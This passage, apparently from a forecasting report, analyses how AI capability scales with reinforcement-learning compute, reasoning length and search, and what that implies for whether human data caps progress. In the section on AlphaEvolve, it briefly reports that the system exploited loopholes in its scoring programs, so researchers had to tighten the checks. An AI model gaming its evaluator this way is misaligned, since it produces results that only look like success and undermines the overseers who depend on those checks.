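The 2026 evidence supports a modest version of the sharpening view. In small models with short training, most of the gain in single-attempt success comes from problems the base model could already solve occasionally. RL also enables models to solve some problems that the base model failed hundreds of times, but makes them fail others that it could solve. The net effect depends on the task, the model and the training recipe, and when models get many attempts, it is often only a few percentage points in either direction.

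Someone who read Yue and colleagues in 2025 might reasonably have doubled their odds on a cap, but they should now reverse most of that increase. If this mixed pattern of results had a 60% chance of appearing under the cap and a 50% chance under either of the other trajectories, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 in favour of the cap. The ratio should not be much higher, because sharpening a base model can still take it past the best humans. The proofs of open conjectures are evidence against the cap whether RL created the ability or brought it out.

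These results are about equally likely under the checkable-only and experience-scaling trajectories, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Experience-scaling predicts Gemma's improvement on BoxNet after practising mathematics, but not its decline on ten other tests. A larger update would take a frontier model that fails all of, say, 100,000 attempts at a task, then does it reliably after practising in a different field.

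## Measured returns to more reinforcement-learning compute and rollouts

Most of those experiments compared models before and after one modest amount of RL training. A forecaster also needs to know how much models would improve with ten or a hundred times as much. Researchers had published little on this until late 2025, partly because a single long run costs more than most university groups can afford.

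Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) published the first large study of returns to reinforcement-learning compute, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and later presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). In most runs, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 similar problems held out of training and recorded the average pass rate.

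### The S-shaped curve

As the computation C increased, the pass rate R followed the same kind of curve that Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted to their much shorter runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

As before, R₀ is the score before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve climbs through the middle.

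Suppose a model starts at 20% and its ceiling is 60%.

| RL computation | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × C_mid | 24% | 20% |
| C_mid | 40% | 40% |
| 10 × C_mid | 56% | 60% |
| 100 × C_mid | 60% | 60% |

With B = 1, the first tenfold increase in compute after the midpoint adds 16 percentage points and the next adds about 3. But around the midpoint the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic compute scale, so a straight line can fit a short run as well as the curve does.

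Khatri and colleagues tested whether they could predict the rest of the curve from its early part. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and the results over the next 50,000 followed the prediction closely. For a much larger model, a prediction fitted on 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Such predictions are useful to a company deciding whether to continue a run, but they are weaker support for a long-range forecast because the tests reached only two to three times the compute used for the fit.

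### What moved the ceiling

The ceiling changed with several choices unrelated to human knowledge, including numerical precision. The software that generates solutions and the software that updates the model round differently, so they calculate slightly different probabilities. In an early version of the recipe, doing the last step of both calculations more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Anyone who had seen only the less precise run could have mistaken the effect of rounding differences for a limit on what RL can teach.

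| Mostly moved the ceiling | Mostly changed the speed |
|---|---|
| Precision of the final calculation | How the update averages over solutions of different lengths |
| The formula that turns scores into updates | How it rescales the scores |
| Number of problems in each step | Which problems the model sees again |
| Maximum length of a solution | How far solution-writing and training overlap in time |
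| Size of the model | |

Raising the maximum solution length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final pass rate. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute, and it had a much higher fitted ceiling.

The researchers then took their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling, but more slowly. So once the recipe was good, the ceiling probably depended on the model's size, the problems and the length limit.

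The curve also describes performance on problems similar to those used in training. In runs with few problems per step, the pass rate on such problems kept rising after scores on other tests had stalled. Khatri and colleagues saw gains carry over to other tests in their better runs, but did not try to predict by how much.

### Why a pass rate has to flatten

Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so every pass-rate curve eventually flattens, even if the model's ability keeps growing. Suppose each tenfold increase in computation multiplies a model's odds of solving a typical problem by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 1, three such increases raise them to 10 to 1, 100 to 1 and then 1,000 to 1. The pass rate rises from 50% to 91%, 99% and then 99.9%, so its gains shrink even though the odds keep growing at the same rate. The formula above gives these numbers if R₀ is 0, A is 100% and B is 1.

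A ceiling below 100% is harder to dismiss, but it can still mislead. Suppose 60% of the problems in a test behave as in that example and the other 40% need a million times as much computation. Between 100 and 10,000 times the starting computation, the pass rate rises only from 59% to 60%, so a researcher would reasonably fit a ceiling of 60%. But at a million times the starting computation, the pass rate reaches 80%. Wrong answers in the answer key would produce a similar plateau, but no amount of computation would raise the pass rate above it.

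A flat pass rate is not enough by itself to conclude that ability has a cap. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using Elo ratings, which have no maximum and in which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute in both games.

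Researchers can rate agents in single-player games by comparing their scores. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran every pair of agents through the same 1,024 versions of a game and counted the higher score as a win. Each tenfold increase in computation added about 240 Elo points in Starpilot, a space shooter, and 224 in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. A straight line fitted to the ratings at small scale extrapolated fairly well to ten times the computation, but a line fitted to the average game score extrapolated badly.

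With a hundred times the computation, the agents scored about 80 points below the prediction in both games. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 120 points when the researchers' formula chose the model size for both runs. The scaling curve may be starting to flatten, or the formula may have chosen a poor size for the largest run. That run scored 54.0% on Craftax, against a previous best of 20.6%, but it played over thirty times as many frames.

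In Craftax, the ranking of two models also reversed at lower compute budgets. The larger model beat the smaller one, fell behind when both had three times the compute, and pulled ahead again at ten times. The researchers think the agents were giving up fighting to learn to enter a dungeon, which required a change of skill rather than more capacity. They doubt that one scaling law holds for every environment. A single dip like this is therefore weak evidence that scaling has reached a limit.

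Elo can also rate open-ended work if judges choose the better of two results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that this provides a natural yardstick. If a system makes independent attempts and always keeps the best, making ten times as many attempts adds exactly 400 Elo points, because the best of ten attempts has a 10 in 11 chance of beating one further attempt.

### More attempts or more problems

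There are several ways to use RL compute. R1-Zero, for example, made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems in every step. With the same number of rollouts, it could have trained for fewer steps and made more attempts per problem.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare such splits on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget up to a point. Runs with many attempts improved more slowly at first than runs with few, but they kept improving for longer and reached better results. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts eventually worked best, and 2,048 were no better.

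On easy problems, the extra attempts mostly made the model more reliable, so it more often got all of four attempts right. On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most 6% of the time, they mostly raised the share of problems with at least one success in four. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 16 attempts hardly ever include a success, but 512 do about 40% of the time.

The number of attempts per problem that gave the best average score was lower on hard problems than on easy ones. Many hard problems still produced no successes, so the attempts on them were wasted, and the model did better when it practised more often on problems it could sometimes solve. Training on many problems at once also made the model worse at some problems as it learned to solve others, but more attempts per problem reduced this interference.

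The number of training problems also limited the gains. With 6,000 problems, the model kept improving as attempts per problem increased, up to 512. With 500 problems, it stopped improving at 256 attempts, and more attempts made it worse on new problems because it overfit the training set. A plateau may therefore mean that a developer has run out of suitable problems, which is a limit on human input if people have to write them, but an engineering problem if models can.

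*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) seems to disagree with the *IsoCompute* experiments about the effect of more attempts per problem. Its theory treats the pass rate like a damped spring moving towards a resting point, and predicts that extra attempts reduce the noise without changing the average path. Experiments on three models, trained on school-level problems with two different numbers of attempts, roughly confirmed this. *IsoCompute* tested a wider range of attempts on harder problems, which probably explains the difference. The theory also assumes that a resting point below 100% exists, so it can explain the shape of a plateau but not show that a model must reach one.

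Some RL computation goes to updating the model and some to grading its output. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), Wilhelm and Kao kept the total roughly fixed for a 3-billion-parameter model. With simple automatic checks, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their computation on updates. When a second model graded the reasoning step by step, the figure was about 44%, since the grader used part of the total. The best split changed again when they judged the runs by a different test. Two companies that report the same amount of RL computation may therefore have used it in rather different ways.

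### Dividing computation between human data and practice

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide it between pre-training and RL. Varying both at full scale would be extremely expensive. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead, with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models learned to predict moves in human games, then imitated written-out lines of play, then practised on puzzles. A model earned a point only if every move of its solution was correct.

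The first result was that human data and practice help each other. The researchers summarised it in a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt, C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. L is the model's loss on human games after pre-training, and f(L) is its score at C_ref, which is higher when the loss is lower. g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with T, the amount of human play in pre-training, and more weakly with N, the number of parameters. So a model pre-trained on more human games started RL from a better position and also learned faster from it.

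The best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The researchers' fitted law estimated that the best share also rose with model size, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. RL on a poorly pre-trained model wasted compute when the budget was small, but further pre-training helped less and less as the budget grew.

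This is consistent with practice becoming the better use of compute as human data runs into diminishing returns. But the estimated share rises slowly and stays well below half, so it doesn't support the version of experience-scaling in which RL comes to dominate. The answer also depends on the measure. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models gained almost nothing from RL, and putting more compute into pre-training often worked better.

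On some hard puzzles, RL raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the model's top three choices, a gain that did not show up in the averages. On other hard puzzles, it made the model more likely to choose a wrong move it already preferred. This may explain why success with one attempt rose while success with sixteen attempts barely changed.

The pattern was similar in a check on mathematics, where a 1-billion-parameter language model learned faster from RL the more text it had been pretrained on, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. If this holds for the largest models, a shortage of good text would slow the gains from RL without stopping them. The researchers caution that their runs were too short to find a ceiling, so their straight-line law describes only the part of the curve before it flattens.

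### Ord's estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord looked for the same kind of curve in the charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning models. The essay followed his argument that RL supplies very little information per rollout, and its conclusion was similarly pessimistic.

When OpenAI announced its model o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME mathematics problems, one varying the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) and the other varying test-time compute. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute, the score rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL and from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute. The RL line was half as steep, so Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, the square of the hundredfold increase needed in test-time compute.

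In a later chart that fitted this estimate, a 10,000-fold increase in RL across o1 and its successor o3 raised the score from about 26% to 88%. On Ord's reading, o3, which had about ten times as much RL as o1, also needed only a third as many tokens to reach the same score. His estimate means that ten times as much RL roughly doubles a model's odds of solving a problem, while ten times as much test-time compute roughly quadruples them.

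Early increases in RL compute were cheap because RL started as a tiny share of the cost of training. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9%. If RL already costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought the leading companies were close to spending as much on RL as on pre-training. He expected that a further 10 or 100 times as much RL might bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability", after which cheap scaling would end. Most later gains would have to come from test-time compute, which users pay for on every task.

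The estimate rests on a few points from one company's charts, mostly for one kind of mathematics test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that slopes read in this way depend on details outsiders can't see. It adds that a better algorithm can make the line much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance climbed more than twice as steeply with their own recipe as with a common older one. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

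Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach a similar score, at roughly a third of the cost. A gain that depends on expensive reasoning may therefore become affordable within a year or two.

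Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. It also accepts that on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, extra thinking often takes less compute than extra RL. But RL can also let a model do tasks that it couldn't have done before with any amount of thinking, and on those tasks the benefit of RL can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

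### How the forecast fared in 2026

The most direct public test came from Cognition, which makes AI programming agents. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) describes further RL on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind K3, had already put it through extensive RL for programming, so further RL should have achieved little if returns had nearly run out.

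| Programming test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Increase in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 26% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 71% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 37% |

The gains were similar in percentage points, at 4.5 to 5.8. Measured in odds, the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was by far the largest, because raising a score already near 90% by that much removes a large share of the remaining failures.

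By Ord's exchange rate, improvements of this size would take two to six times as much RL in total as K3 had received. Cognition does not say how much compute it used, so the result can't confirm or refute his rate, but it suggests that a heavily trained model can still learn a substantial amount from practice. Cognition also penalized cost in the model's reward, and reports better results than K3 across the whole range of spending per task. At least here, the gains from RL did not depend on longer and more expensive outputs.

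The gain may come as much from new tasks as from more compute. Cognition tripled its number of RL environments and repeatedly used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its graders harder to fool. For its model Muse Spark 1.2, Meta likewise "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and made the environments more varied, according to the announcement quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). The *IsoCompute* results suggest that tasks and compute have to grow together.

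Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its model MAI-Thinking-1 so that performance would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of computation for many thousands of steps. It shows this pattern on contest mathematics and hard programming problems. The pattern is compatible with Ord's view, since each equal gain still takes ten times as much computation as the one before. He disagrees with more optimistic forecasters about whether developers can keep paying for the next gain or keep making it cheaper.

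By December 2026, the general slowdown that Ord's essay seemed to imply had not appeared. AI systems had proved open conjectures in mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, twice SWE-2's score. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from RL, better algorithms, pre-training or longer thinking. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) noted in April that nobody had independently audited Ord's chain of estimates. It also reported that Ord now describes his forecast as "appreciable slowing in 2027+". It is too early to judge that version. The stronger claim, that companies were losing the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence, looks doubtful.

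Together, these measurements are modest evidence against a cap at the level of the best humans. If continued gains on scored tasks had a 75% chance of appearing by now under either the checkable-only or the experience-scaling trajectory, and a 55% chance under the cap, the likelihood ratio is about 1.4. It should not be much higher, because a cap also allows gains until a model reaches expert level, and hardly any of these curves show how the best human would score. The ratio between checkable-only and experience-scaling is about 1, because nearly every point on the curves came from an automatic score.

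### Curve shapes that would separate the trajectories

A more informative chart would plot RL computation on a logarithmic axis, cover at least a hundredfold range, and rate the best human experts on the same measure as the models. That measure should have no maximum score near the range of interest. Developers would also have to add new problems as they added computation. Otherwise, the curve could flatten just because the model had learned all it could from the old ones.

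| What the chart measures | Human-data-capped | Checkable-only | Experience-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on a fixed test | Flattens | Flattens | Flattens |
| Elo on automatically scored tasks | Bends near the best human | Passes the best human without bending | Passes the best human without bending |
| Elo from blind comparisons of work that no program can check | Bends at or below the best human | Bends at or below the best human | Passes the best human, perhaps later |
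| Fitted ceilings for different models and recipes | Cluster near expert level | Cluster near expert level only on unscored work | Keep moving up with better models and recipes |

The level at which improvement slows matters more than the slowdown itself. A small model may level off far below the best human because it is small, and a Go program may slow down far above the best human because there is little left to learn about the game. If human data sets the cap, models of different sizes, trained with different recipes, should all slow down at about the level of the best people. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues measured changed with model size and even with how numbers were rounded, so they don't fit this prediction, but the models were too weak to test it properly.

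The most useful experiment would train copies of one strong model with 1, 10 and 100 times a baseline amount of RL, using only mathematics and programming. Judges who didn't know who wrote what would then compare the copies' legal arguments or historical essays with those of leading experts. If the ratings rose with each tenfold increase and passed the experts', a forecaster who had given that outcome a 50% chance under experience-scaling and a 10% chance under checkable-only would multiply the odds favoring experience-scaling by five, a far larger update than any published curve supports.

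## Measured returns to more computation when a model is used

A developer pays for RL once, during training, but someone has to pay for test-time compute on every task.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training that raises a model's score by 10 points, then runs a billion tasks on it. The gain costs 10 cents per task, and less if people use the model more. Now suppose the model instead gets the same 10 points by reasoning for thirty times as long, which raises the cost of an answer from 2 cents to 60 cents. That adds 58 cents per task, or $580 million for the billion tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that this kind of spending can grow only so far before the AI is too expensive to be useful.

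A forecaster who confuses the two kinds of gain may expect an ability to be cheap and widespread when only a large budget can reproduce the result. Dismissing such results is also a mistake, because an answer worth millions only has to be paid for once.

### How much of the early gain came from longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the gain from using the same computation better from the gain from using more of it. He studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the first reasoning models, and assumed that its starting point was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. Using Epoch AI's data, he plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, drew a line through them, and read off the score at the number of tokens the older model used. The difference between that score and the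 older model's is the gain from better use of the same computation, and the rest of the improvement came from writing more tokens.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

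On the first test, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's answers. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to longer reasoning. They compared the older model to Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched off, but Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much, so some of the improvement they credited to training came from the extra length.

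The split depends on which of the two changes is counted first. If the older model had written thirty times as much, it might have rambled and gained almost nothing, in which case the whole improvement required training. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use long reasoning productively. His percentages therefore show how much of the gain users have to keep paying for, not how much of it the model would have had without RL.

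These figures are now dated and cover one pair of models. Repeating the calculation requires a reasoning model and its base model, which companies rarely release together. Studies from 2026 have mostly measured how scores change with the amount of computation a model uses to answer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much when answering to make up for it. Models with more training scored higher at every level of computation tested, so the best results needed both more training and more computation when answering.

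*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared successive Anthropic and OpenAI models at the same large compute budgets. The newer models could solve a larger share of the tasks on all six tests compared, and they solved them more reliably on five. On four tests, they also needed fewer tokens per solution. Recent progress has therefore come from more than just using additional computation on each task.

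Some of the growth in spending also reflects larger tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the fewest tokens any agent used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. Agents need millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. A person would also charge more for the longer task, so it is more useful to compare an agent's cost with the cost of having a person do the same task.

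### Reasoning past the longest effort seen in training

During RL, a model practises with some maximum amount of computation per task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at that maximum from models that keep improving when given more computation than they practised with. He calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

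A single unusually long training task shouldn't set the maximum, because a model learns little from one task. Tillman therefore defines N as the level of effort such that 99% of training computation went to tasks that each used N or less. He describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend would have predicted:

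slope = (actual score − score at N) / (predicted score − score at N)

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens and the score rises by 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens up to N. The last column below shows a model with a slope of 0.5 up to a ceiling of 20.

| Tokens per task | Earlier trend continued | No extrapolation | Slope 0.5, ceiling 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
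| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| 2 million | 63% | 50% | 56.5% |
| 10 million | 70% | 50% | 56.5% |

At 10 million tokens, the model has gained only 6.5 points, compared with the 20 the trend predicts, so the slope has fallen to about 0.33.

Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had almost no extrapolation, and that companies began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects the highest ceilings in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily tell when it has made some progress. Outsiders can rarely confirm this for a particular commercial model because companies don't publish N.

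Research on open models supports the first part of his history. In *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025), several open reasoning models barely improved on contest mathematics when their limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training limit. A tight limit during RL can also teach a model not to think for long. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied this limit and found that the differences between the models persisted when all of them could write 4,096 tokens in the test.

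Setlur and colleagues traced extrapolation, or continued improvement beyond the computation limit used in training, to models being better at checking answers than finding them. A 3-billion-parameter model had this advantage in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, it kept improving at 8 to 16 times its training limit. The same model was poor at checking long multiplications, and its accuracy on them rose by at most 2 points with 16 times the computation. It extrapolated well on these problems if the researchers first taught it to check its work.

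If each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that makes twenty independent guesses and always recognises a right answer will succeed 88% of the time. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, its final answer will still be right only 10% of the time.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, reached a much higher ceiling. Their 4-billion-parameter model reasons for a while, writes a short summary, discards the reasoning and continues from the summary. They trained it with a budget of 16,000 tokens. On a mathematics contest, its score rose from 40% at 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% at 512,000, which is 32 times the training budget. The effective multiple may be smaller than 32, because training also reused stored summaries from earlier rounds. Although this training used only mathematics problems, the model also did substantially better than its base model on science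 questions when both could reason at length.

Better memory handling may raise the ceiling further, as Tillman predicts. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Cabral (2026) let models decide when to summarise their earlier work. GPT 6.1, limited to 32,000 tokens at once, then scored 56% on a document research test, up from 21%.

### Which tasks reward longer effort

McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the attempts they were told whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, given its score).

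| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 15.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.2 points | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
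| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |

The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because their budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Its answers are open-ended, and a language model grades them against criteria that doctors wrote.

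However, the medical answers varied in quality. When the researchers divided the same budget among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one answer above a fixed standard rose from 50% to 78%. A user would benefit only if something could pick out the better answer, and models working without feedback often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The flat result may also be due as much to the limits of the grader, an older and fairly small model, as to the limits of longer thinking.

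In cybersecurity tests, where a model proves it has succeeded by capturing a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that with a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the best models could complete much longer tasks 80% of the time, up from about 2 hours of human work to 14. It also cites a software test in which a recent model made progress with up to a billion tokens on one program. The model's training attempts were probably much shorter, because ten thousand attempts of that length would take ten trillion tokens.

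MIRI found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every period it studied, but that the amount of computation models could usefully spend before then has grown over time.

### Many attempts and a reliable check

A developer can also generate many candidate answers and keep those that pass an automated check. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, cites the early example of DeepMind's AlphaCode, which solved almost no programming problems with one attempt, over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million.

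METR also quotes *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one right answer kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. When answers couldn't be checked automatically, the usual ways of choosing among them stopped helping after several hundred attempts. Stanford course slides (2026) give a limit of under 100 attempts for majority voting.

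The checker has to be more reliable as correct answers become rarer. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. It then accepts about ten wrong answers for each correct one, so only 9% of accepted answers are correct, and making more attempts doesn't change that proportion. If the checker instead accepts one wrong answer in a million, 99.9% of accepted answers are correct.

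Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) turned this filtering into a guided search. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each version, and the better versions go into the prompts for the next round. Because partial progress raises the score, the system can reach a solution in many small steps that it would hardly ever produce in one attempt. The language models don't change, so all of the improvement comes from computation used on the problem.

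AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth. Later in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. It readily exploited loopholes in the scoring programs, such as tolerance for small numerical errors, so they had to write stricter checks.

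More recent agents can do a similar search without specialised search methods. *CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) describes a general method for trimming an agent's record of its past work so that the agent can continue for over a million tokens. In a test of speeding up programs for AI chips, the agent achieved a 2.23-fold speed-up after 200 steps and 3.58-fold after 400, more than specialised search methods achieved. Running time is an unusually good score because it is easy to measure and has no natural limit near the human level.

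### What the trajectories predict

If human data caps AI progress, extra effort should help until the model has used what it learned from people, then stop helping. Stored examples can't easily explain continued gains at many times the training effort, since hardly any human text records millions of tokens of continuous work on one problem. They could still explain each step, because a model might combine ordinary ideas, check them as people do and reach an unusual result by continuing for longer, much as a sharpened model can complete a long proof.

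If the gains in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity had a 75% chance of appearing under either of the other trajectories and a 50% chance under a cap, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 against the cap. A forecaster who has already counted the RL training curves should use about 1.3, because RL taught the models to use the extra computation.

This division between fields fits the checkable-only trajectory better than experience-scaling. Extra effort helped most where a program, or the model itself, could detect progress, and it did little for medical advice. One open-ended test with a weak grader justifies a ratio of at most about 1.3 in favour of checkable-only. If models learn to judge open-ended work more finely, as Tillman expects, extrapolation could extend to that work and reverse the update.

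METR describes a direct way to compare agents with people, in which researchers give an agent and a human expert equal budgets and find the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well. On most tasks today, agents win at small budgets and people win at large ones, because people gain more from additional time. If human data caps progress, the largest budget at which agents keep up should stay finite on difficult work, however cheap they become. If progress scales with experience, that budget should keep growing until agents win at every budget, including on work that no program can score.

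## Company disclosures on how much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Developers see their own scaling curves long before anyone else does, and they decide how to divide their compute partly based on those curves. If reinforcement learning were yielding little improvement at the leading companies, they would probably stop increasing its share of compute. But companies seldom publish that share, and the available figures count different things.

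### The figures so far

The clearest early figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose RL took 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to Ghosh and colleagues. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which xAI showed in a chart in July 2025.

A tenfold increase in RL compute is hard to interpret without knowing RL's starting share of training compute. If other training compute stays fixed, the increase would raise RL's share from 1% to about 9%, or from 10% to about 53%.

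In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, outside analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated in January that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much compute on post-training (everything after pre-training) as on pre-training. They thought Google had probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. They wrote that Google spent more on Gemini 3, but still little compared with other leading companies.

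The highest figures for single models come from Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor made this model by scaling up RL twentyfold on the same pre-trained model as its predecessor, and that post-training used more compute than pre-training. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor gives a figure of 85%, but this covers "additional training and RL". Cursor built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* explains that Cursor's previous model, Composer 2, started from the same base and was further pre-trained on code-heavy text before any RL. If the 85% includes similar training, RL's own share is lower.

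For Moonshot's later Kimi K3, codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes RL in 51 million sandboxes, which are virtual computers where the model can work without affecting anything else. Calculating RL's share of training compute from that count would require knowing how much compute each sandbox used.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart by SemiAnalysis, which also published Kourabi and Patel's article. The chart estimates how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%.

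| Date of figure | Model or company | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL was 3.75% of pre-training | Estimated from chip-hours |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, o1 to o3 | Over ten times as much RL | Disclosed, share unknown |
| July 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 to Grok 4 | About ten times as much RL | Read off a chart, share unknown |
| January 2026 | Alibaba, Qwen | Post-training was about 5% of pre-training | Estimated |
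| January 2026 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-training was probably under 5% of pre-training | Estimated |
| February 2026 | Cursor, Composer 1.5 | Post-training exceeded pre-training | Disclosed, second-hand |
| May 2026 | Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 85% for additional training and RL | Disclosed |
| July 2026 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 51 million sandboxes | Disclosed, second-hand, share unknown |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI combined | Post-training and RL were 55% of all compute | Estimated |

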